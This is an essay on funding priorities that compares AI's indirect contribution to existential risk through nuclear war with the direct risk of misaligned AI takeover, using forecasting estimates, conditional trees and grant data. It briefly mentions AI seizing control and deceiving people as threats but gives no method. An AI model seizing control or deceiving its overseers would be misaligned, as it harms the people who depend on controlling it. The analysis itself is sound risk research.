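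Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the figure for misaligned AI were three times too high and the one for nuclear war three times too low, direct AI risk would still be 11 times as large as nuclear risk. With the opposite errors, it would be 900 times as large. The reviewer thought a factor of three was a surprisingly small margin of error for such a difficult subject and that some estimates might not have the right number of zeros.

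Ord's category "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. It mainly refers to a system that seizes control, but it might include misuse, or systems that destabilise nuclear strategy without having goals of their own. If it includes such systems, Ord's 10% estimate for unaligned AI already covers some AI-related nuclear wars, and a researcher who added AI's indirect contribution to Ord's total would count them twice.

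### If humanity is less likely to recover

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated a 4% to 8% chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Combined with Ord's 0.1%, this implies that about one in 40 to one in 80 such disasters would permanently destroy humanity's potential. That gives a rough idea of how optimistic Ord was about recovery, though the two estimates cover slightly different periods and he did not derive his this way.

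Someone more pessimistic about recovery will get very different results. The next table is based on the 12 experts' 8% and on two illustrative assumptions, that this figure leaves out AI and that AI would raise it by half, to 12%.

| Chance that humanity never recovers from such a disaster | Nuclear risk without AI | Risk that AI adds | Compared with a direct AI risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.04 points | 1/250 |
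| 10% | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 1/25 |
| 50% | 4% | 2 points | 1/5 |

If Ord's 10% estimate for misaligned AI is right, AI would add less risk through nuclear war than through takeover, even in the last row. Many people think 10% is too high. If the risk of takeover were 1%, the 0.4 points in the middle row would be two-fifths as large as that risk, and the two points in the last row would be twice as large. People who think that takeover is unlikely and recovery is difficult therefore have good reason to worry more about AI's effect on nuclear war than about takeover.

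### Why AI's effect is the most uncertain number

The 50% increase in the table is invented because there are no cases from which to estimate it. Historians can study wars and false alarms from before modern AI, and can at least count how often nuclear powers came close to fighting. But nobody has seen a nuclear war that AI helped to cause, or a century in which great powers had advanced AI and stayed at peace.

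The estimated effect also depends on what forecasters compare today's plans with. The expert survey's 20% figure comes from comparing them with an agreement not to use high-risk AI in nuclear command. It can't be used to argue for or against halting AI development, because a halt would also affect intelligence, the economy and the balance of power.

Forecasters may disagree about whether a given event makes the world safer. Williams and colleagues asked about the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon. About half of the experts and 60% of the superforecasters would raise their forecast of a catastrophe, but roughly 15% of all participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to take safety more seriously. An accident with military AI could have similarly mixed effects. It might damage trust between two rivals but also persuade them to keep such systems away from nuclear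 weapons.

Separate estimates for each of AI's effects would not solve the problem, because the effects interact. Better missile detection may be harmless while two countries trust each other but dangerous once an AI race has made them suspicious. A forecaster who considers detection alone, as in the question about submarines, may reasonably say that it does not change the risk. Adding several such answers could give a total of zero for a dangerous combination.

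### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram that can make the problem more manageable by dividing a distant outcome into a series of nearer questions. Each branch is a possible answer with a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes all the earlier answers on that path. The table of events before 2030 gives the simplest kind of tree, with one question followed by the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

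A researcher could add AI to these estimates by first asking how likely it is that AI will be able to do most AI research by 2030. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 40%, and that China has a 31% chance of invading Taiwan if it happens and a 21% chance if it does not. The overall chance of an invasion is then still the experts' 25%. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 11.5% with an invasion and 2.8% without one, as in the earlier table, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 5.5% if AI can do most AI research by 2030 and 4.7% if it cannot.

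The difference in the chance of nuclear catastrophe is about 0.9 percentage points. If one nuclear catastrophe in 100 were permanent, fast progress would add about 0.009 points of existential risk through this path. A critic who found that too low could identify which number to change. Someone who thought fast AI would make war over Taiwan less likely could swap the 31% and the 21%, adjust the overall chance and recalculate the rest of the tree.

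Forecasters who use a tree must also be consistent. If someone gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe overall, they can't put the chance above 5% both if there is an invasion and if there isn't. Williams and colleagues removed at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because the answers contradicted each other or the written explanations, although the removals affected fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed.

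The best questions for the early branches can be answered soon, and their answers would change the final estimate. By the experts' figures, a question about Taiwan would be more useful than one about a war between the United States and Russia, because either answer would be informative. As answers arrive, researchers can also see which forecasters were right about the early branches and give their views more weight.

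The later branches of a forecasting tree remain guesses. A forecaster who is right about AI progress in 2030 may still be wrong about whether survivors could rebuild in 2060. Five yes-or-no questions also produce 32 paths, more than most people could think through carefully. If the researcher keeps only a few familiar paths, the tree will leave out combinations that nobody expected.

A tree also doesn't show what causes what. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to ask, for example, how the chance of war would change if a technical obstacle delayed AI by five years and everything before the delay stayed the same.

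### Should anyone put numbers on these risks?

Some critics think that estimates such as Ord's create more confidence than they deserve. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that skilled forecasters beat other people comes from questions with answers one to six months away. Estimates of catastrophic risks can also differ by several orders of magnitude. A reader of the review of Ord's estimates objected that it is meaningless to call a single probability accurate. If someone makes hundreds of forecasts, one can check whether the events they rate at 10% happen about a tenth of the time, but existential catastrophes don't provide that many cases.

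Williams and colleagues tried to get around this by asking people to predict the median expert's answers as well as the events themselves. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the median expert's estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, but worse at predicting the medians for the nearer events. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's estimate for a catastrophe gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who were best. This might mean that the most alarmed experts have worse judgment in general, or just that people with unusual opinions overestimate how many others share them. There is some evidence that people who predict a group's views well also predict events well, but Williams and colleagues caution that it may not apply to events decades away.

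Few of the experts surveyed came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the survey was only in English. Most participants worked at universities and think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces. If people with similar training read the same books, their agreement on a number is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewer of Ord's estimates also worried that readers would anchor on his figures. Later estimates might then resemble his because people had started from them.

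Part of the disagreement is about values, which no survey can settle. Two researchers could agree on exactly what the world would be like 500 years after a nuclear war and still disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential. If only one of them regarded a small, peaceful farming society as a tragedy, they would give different estimates of existential risk from the same facts.

Vermeer doubted that predictions of human extinction from AI, which often range from 0% to 10%, were much use for making policy. His team instead worked out what an AI system would need to be able to do to cause extinction. Governments can watch for these abilities, such as deceiving people or running factories without human help, even if they have no probability estimate. But this approach can't help them decide how to divide spending between preventing AI-driven extinction and preventing nuclear war.

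People who favour numerical estimates reply that verbal ones hide disagreements. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military chiefs thought the plan had a 30% chance of success. They told President John F. Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers thought "a real possibility" meant anything from 20% to 80%. Two officials could therefore both call AI-driven nuclear war "a real possibility" without realising that they disagree about how likely it is.

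Decisions also rest on estimates, even if no one writes them down. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. Hawks in the American government wanted the policy most likely to force the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, even if that made the policy less effective. Each side had to judge how likely disaster was, and so did the president in choosing between them.

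This reply does not justify an estimate to two decimal places, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose that a foundation can pay either to reduce the direct risk from AI by a hundredth or to prevent half of AI's contribution to existential risk from nuclear war. If it accepts Ord's 10% for direct AI risk, the first option lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. The second lowers it by more only if AI adds more than 0.2 points through nuclear war. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 points would lead to the same choice, because both are far below 0.2. The foundation would need a better estimate if its range included 0.2, as it might if its staff thought humanity would fail to recover from one large nuclear war in ten.

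## Whether the idea helps to set priorities

A foundation can know how much a factor adds to existential risk and still not know whether to spend money on it. Even if great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk, as Ord guessed, a $5 million grant might do almost nothing to prevent it. A much smaller factor could be a better target if the same grant would nearly eliminate it.

### What one more grant changes

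The value of a grant depends on how much it changes the factor, and on how much that change lowers total existential risk. Multiplying the two gives the marginal value of the money, meaning what it achieves on top of the work that people are already doing:

**fall in total risk per dollar = change in the factor per dollar × fall in total risk per unit of change in the factor**

In an earlier invented example, cutting the chance of great-power war by one percentage point lowered total existential risk by 0.05 points. If $5 million spent on talks between rival governments cut the chance of war by 0.01 points, total risk would fall by 0.0005 points, or one in 200,000.

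How much work has already been done on a problem matters because people tend to do the easiest and most useful things first. The tenth team to study false alarms will probably find less than the first did, so a dollar often achieves more on a problem that few people work on. But a funder who has already estimated what a particular grant would achieve shouldn't add a bonus for neglect, because the estimate already accounts for it. Some problems also get little money because nobody has found anything useful to do about them.

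Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, published the guide *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* in 2023. The guide looks for "impact multipliers", features that make one grant more effective than another, instead of trying to calculate how many lives a grant would save per dollar. For example, if a terrorist nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war would kill a billion, preventing the war would be 10,000 times as valuable, all else equal. The guide also favours strategies that few others fund, work on the great powers, and advocacy that changes how governments spend their much larger budgets.

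All else is rarely equal, though. A grant to secure a poorly guarded store of uranium might clearly reduce the chance of terrorism, while a grant for research on great-power deterrence might have no effect. With a multiplier of 10,000, the deterrence research could still be the better choice, but only if the funder believed it would have some effect.

### An alignment project and a nuclear project

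Suppose a foundation can give $5 million either to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or to a project that reduces the risk of nuclear war. The starting risks, 10% from misaligned AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, are Ord's estimates, but the projects' effects are invented. The alignment project lowers the AI risk by one part in 5,000. The nuclear project lowers the nuclear risk by one part in 200, a larger proportion, because fewer people work on the problem. Each later row of the table changes one assumption.

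| Assumptions | Fall in total risk from the alignment project | Fall in total risk from the nuclear project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.0020 points | 0.0005 points |
| Direct AI risk is 1%, not 10% | 0.0002 points | 0.0005 points |
| Existential risk from nuclear war is 1%, not 0.1% | 0.0020 points | 0.0050 points |
| Alignment is so crowded that the project achieves a tenth as much | 0.0002 points | 0.0005 points |
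| The nuclear project also lowers direct AI risk by one part in 5,000 | 0.0020 points | 0.0025 points |

The alignment project is four times as good as the nuclear project under the starting assumptions, but the nuclear project is better in every other row. The ranking reverses if direct AI risk is below 2.5%, or if the existential risk from nuclear war is above 0.4%. A nuclear risk of 0.4% isn't extreme, since the 12 experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If humanity had a 5% chance of never recovering from such a disaster, the existential risk would be 0.4%.

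The nuclear project in the last row barely reduces direct AI risk, but that risk is so large that this side effect lowers total risk four times as much as the main effect does. A funder who accepts Ord's figures should therefore choose nuclear projects partly for their effect on the AI race. Talks that make American and Chinese officials less afraid of each other's AI might have a useful side effect, while a repair to one country's radar probably would not. A project could instead draw generals' attention to AI. If that raised direct AI risk by one part in 5,000, total risk would rise by 0.0015 points even though nuclear war became less likely.

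### What speaks for working on factors

Dafoe argued that a government may prevent more cancer deaths by reducing smoking than by investing in chemotherapy. Someone who never smokes is also less likely to get heart disease, which chemotherapy does not prevent. Better relations between great powers could similarly lower the risks from nuclear war, biological weapons and a careless AI race.

But smoking is an unusually good case, because governments can tax cigarettes and count how many people quit. The comparison shows that a factor can be the better target, but a funder still has to find out whether that is true of a particular factor.

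Work on a risk factor can also remain useful if people are wrong about which catastrophe is most likely. Suppose that a project against engineered pandemics would lower total risk by four units if pandemics are the main danger and by nothing otherwise, while a project to improve relations between great powers would lower it by 1.5 units in either case. A funder who is 50% sure that pandemics are the main danger should still choose the pandemic project, because its expected reduction is two units. The great-power project is better only if the funder is less than 37.5% sure.

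Many funders may be unsure which danger to prioritize, which gives them a reason to spread their effort across several. In a 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, none of the five named scenarios had a median probability above 12.5%. A specialist with good evidence for one danger has less reason to spread their effort.

People who work on factors can also use existing policy tools, such as arms-control talks, military hotlines, technical standards and public budgets, whereas alignment researchers often have to invent their methods as well as apply them. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes a $100,000 grant to add advanced AI to a course for arms-control negotiators, most of whom know little about how fast AI is progressing. The course already had teachers and students, so the grant had to pay only for the new material.

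Advocacy can be cheap for the same reason. According to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, a $550,000 grant launched Global Shield, an advocacy group whose influence on the US Congress led RAND to assess existential risks for the Department of Homeland Security. The funder is describing its own success, and an assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Still, a foundation could hardly have ordered such a study from a government by itself.

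Because no one knows which of these routes will matter most, Dafoe recommended a diverse portfolio. He acknowledged that this makes priorities harder to set. Someone who considers only superintelligence important can ignore most of social science, but anyone who gives some weight to trade, deterrence and surveillance has to compare them all. Diminishing returns are another reason to diversify. If the first few grants in each area do the most good, a funder may achieve more by supporting several areas than by putting everything into the one that looks best at the start.

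### Effort taken from direct AI risk

The most common worry about a broad view is that it will draw money and talented people away from direct AI risk to less important work. Dafoe himself warned that too broad a definition of the subject could do this.

The harm from dilution depends on what the people and money would otherwise have done. Under the table's starting assumptions, moving $5 million from alignment to the nuclear project would lose 0.0020 points of risk reduction and gain 0.0005. If the nuclear project attracted money that would never have gone to alignment, nothing would be lost. The loss would equal the gain if a quarter of the project's money would otherwise have paid for equally good alignment work.

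For some nuclear funders, the share is probably well below a quarter. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reports that the foundation has made more than 600 grants for nuclear security since 1983, long before alignment research was a field. By contrast, the Founders Pledge fund covers every kind of catastrophe, including work on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI, so spending more on one leaves less for the others.

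The same is true of careers. An expert on submarine sonar would probably not have become an alignment researcher, but a graduate in machine learning who joins a project on military AI might have. Organisations that recruit for both fields could limit the dilution by looking for people who are much better suited to one of them.

### Effects in the wrong direction

A project to reduce a risk factor can also make things worse. Founders Pledge points out that even nuclear disarmament could backfire if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones. A stolen sample of an engineered pathogen could infect the whole world, while a stolen bomb would do limited damage. Partial arms cuts might also lead a state to aim its few remaining weapons at cities.

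Founders Pledge recommends work on what to do after the first nuclear weapon has gone off, such as ways to stop the war from growing, and considers this work badly neglected. The approach has a clear appeal for reducing existential risk, because humanity is least likely to recover from the largest wars. Critics object that such plans may make a nuclear war look winnable and so make it more likely. Founders Pledge accepts the concern as fair and wants more research on it.

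Uncertainty about whether a project would raise or lower a risk reduces the project's value but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by one unit. The expected reduction is 0.2 units, a fifth of what certain success would achieve. Research that raised the chance of success to 70% would double the expected reduction to 0.4 units, so it might be worth funding before the project. Funders can also prefer projects that are easier to stop if the effects turn out to be bad, such as a series of talks rather than a new weapons policy.

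Alignment research can also backfire, for instance by making a system look safe enough that a company releases it too early. The objection therefore applies to both kinds of work, but it may apply more strongly to work on risk factors, because more people have to respond to such a project before it affects the risk, and any of them may respond unexpectedly.

### Slow repairs and short timelines

Some people expect that within a few years there will be AI that could take over the world. If they are right, there may be no time to rebuild a health agency or restore trust in government. Suppose such a repair takes eight years and there is a 60% chance that the dangerous period will be over by then. The repair would lose 60% of its expected value, while a project that takes one year may lose hardly any.

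This is a good argument against the slowest projects, but not against all work on factors. A government can order its armed forces to keep language models away from nuclear launch decisions without first repairing its institutions. A working channel between Washington and Beijing might be most valuable while AI is advancing quickly, because that is when each side is most likely to misjudge the other. Short timelines also leave less time for alignment research.

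Even the fast options take longer than their supporters may hope. Carnegie Corporation and several partners launched a fund for nuclear projects in April 2025 and announced its first grants in January 2026. The researchers then had to do the work. A funder with short timelines would have to ask how soon a grant could change an official's decision, as well as how much it might achieve.

### A test for claims about risk factors

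Almost anything can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe by some route. The EA Forum's topic page on existential risk factors lists posts that users have tagged, including ones about volcanic eruptions, climate change, malevolent people in charge of AGI and one researcher's experiences as a woman in Silicon Valley. A tag shows only that someone thought the post was relevant. But if a subject counts as a risk factor whenever someone can describe a way it might contribute to a catastrophe, the label doesn't help in choosing between subjects.

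A claim that AI is a risk factor becomes useful for setting priorities when it names four things:

- the variable that AI changes
- the direction of the change
- the rough size of the effect
- a lever, meaning something that a particular person or organisation could do about it

The claim that warning officers catch a smaller share of false alarms once they are used to reliable software can help to set priorities. An armed force could measure that share in exercises and see whether regular drills with planted false alarms raised it. The claim that AI undermines trust, which societies need in a crisis, doesn't help because it leaves out whose trust in whom is meant and what anyone could do about it.

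A claim can pass the test and still be false, since anyone can make up a variable and a number. The test makes the claim specific enough to check. The test could also favour dangers that are easy to measure over ones that are hard to measure, such as a secret plan for a coup. A funder could allow for this by paying for a small study when a claim lacks an estimate of size, and keeping large programmes for claims that have all four parts.

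### How much money there is

Philanthropic funding for nuclear security was about $47 million a year when the MacArthur Foundation, its largest private source, decided to leave the field. MacArthur had given about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020. Its departure left roughly $30 million a year, according to Founders Pledge. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 also removed a donor that had begun to support nuclear work.

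Some money has since returned through a fund that Carnegie Corporation organised in 2025, which started with pledges of up to $10.2 million from donors including Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call and that 12 of them shared $5.44 million. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the proposals that the group considered promising totalled more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount. The group held a second call in May 2026.

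These figures suggest that a new donor would find plenty to support. They are weaker evidence of how much good the donor would do, because the group presumably chose the best proposals first. Governments also spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do, so losing a foundation cuts total spending by a much smaller percentage than it cuts philanthropic spending. Foundations may still be hard to replace for work that governments won't pay for, such as criticism of their own policies or unofficial talks with a rival.

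Founders Pledge says that its small grant of $200,000 restarted the only regular talks between American and Chinese experts on strategic nuclear issues, which were close to ending for lack of money. The grant clearly affected whether the talks happened, but it is much harder to know whether they made war less likely.

Lack of money is not the only limit, either. The Founders Pledge fund for global catastrophic risks gave out about $1.7 million in 2025 and still had almost $7.5 million in December. Founders Pledge says that much of the money arrived late in the year and that it will spend most of it in the coming quarters. At least for that fund, extra money donated in early 2026 might have gone unspent until a good project was found.

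### Four interventions compared

The next table applies the test to one intervention against each of the main dangers discussed so far: errors in nuclear command, conflict between great powers, damage to public judgement and weakened institutions.

| Intervention | What AI may do without it | Estimated size | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | Raise the chance that a false alarm or bad advice leads to a launch | An agreement would make a nuclear catastrophe 7% to 20% less likely | Rules that nuclear states adopt alone or together |
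| A channel for AI incidents | Raise the chance that a government mistakes an accidental break-in for an attack | None | A US–China agreement and national reporting laws |
| Provenance standards for media | Make genuine recordings less convincing as evidence | None for existential risk | Standards for cameras, software and platforms |
| Technical capacity in government | Leave officials less able to judge the systems they regulate and use | None | Public budgets and recruitment |

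**Limits on AI in nuclear command** come closest to passing the whole test. The 7% and 20% are the median answers of superforecasters and nuclear experts about a joint framework that would rule out high-risk AI. Poorly written limits could also exclude software that prevents false alarms, so they have to distinguish between uses. Founders Pledge considers AI that tries to predict an attack before it starts potentially dangerous. In the 1980s, a Soviet programme called RYaN tried to do this from indicators such as how much blood Western blood banks held. A modern version would have no real attacks to learn from either, and might give false warnings.

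Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their November 2026 meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. A foundation could pay for such scenarios to help officials decide which uses to forbid.

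Few organisations seem to specialise in this problem. Longview gives particular attention to AI and nuclear weapons, but none of the 12 projects that shared the $5.44 million has AI in its title. The closest is a $385,000 grant to Perry World House for ways to build confidence between the United States and China as new technologies emerge. Governments do much more work of their own on nuclear command, most of it in secret, so an outside researcher might unknowingly repeat some of it.

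**A channel for AI incidents** could reduce risk in an obvious way, but there is no estimate of how much. A forecaster would have to guess how likely an accidental break-in is to start a war and how often a warning would prevent it. Suppose the chance of such a war this century is 0.5%, and a good channel would prevent a fifth of these wars. The chance of great-power war would then fall by 0.1 percentage points. If each point of war risk adds 0.05 points of existential risk, as in the earlier example, total existential risk would fall by 0.005 points. The true figure could easily be a hundred times smaller, since AI accidents have not yet started any war.

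Both presidents already support the channel, so another report in favour of one would add little. The open questions are about its details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that also has programmes on AI in nuclear command and on crisis communication.

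Another gap is the information governments get from AI companies. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and no central body specialises in its safety. Since the channel depends on such reports, extra effort would probably achieve more on reporting rules than on the channel itself.

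Foundations already fund much of the dialogue between experts. In 2025 the Founders Pledge fund gave $200,000 for talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and biosecurity, $140,000 to plan new talks on AGI, and $50,000 to bring the results of existing talks to US officials. These sums are small, but they all support similar conversations among a limited number of experts, so another grant might only pay for the same people to meet again.

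Provenance standards would put digital signatures on more recordings. In the earlier example of a suspected outbreak, a convincing hospital video raised a health agency's confidence in a report only from 10% to 25%. If a fifth of genuine videos carried a trusted signature, and there were only a 1% chance of a signed fake when the report was false, a signed video would justify raising the estimate to about 67%. But most genuine videos would still be unsigned, and officials might wrongly dismiss them for that reason.

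The effect on belief is fairly clear, but the effect on existential risk is not. Technology companies and news organisations would have to do most of the work on provenance standards, and they have other reasons to do it, such as preventing fraud. None of the ten projects that the Founders Pledge fund supported in 2025 concerned provenance. The nearest was a grant of $100,000 for journalism about AI. This suggests that funders concerned with existential risk neglect the area, but it doesn't show that the standards lack money overall.

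**Technical capacity in government** includes the staff and computers needed to test AI models. Lee and Hedlin report that the main US federal centre for testing AI, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. This comparison exaggerates the difference in need, because the British institute can test American models too, but it suggests that the American centre is underfunded given how many of these models are American.

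Britain's budget for this single institute is about three times what foundations were spending on nuclear security after MacArthur left. A foundation could not easily match that budget, but it could help governments recruit. The Founders Pledge fund gave $150,000 to place an expert on AI and biosecurity in the US government. One adviser might have a large influence on an agency with few specialists, but might also leave before the next crisis. Persuading Congress to double the American centre's budget would add $15 million a year, a hundred times that grant.

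Nobody has estimated how much existential risk governments would remove by hiring officials who can test AI models, but these officials would make some of the other measures more effective. They could help decide which models are too dangerous for nuclear command, and could judge whether a company's account of an accident is believable before passing it to Beijing. Funding an incident channel may achieve little until a government has hired such officials.
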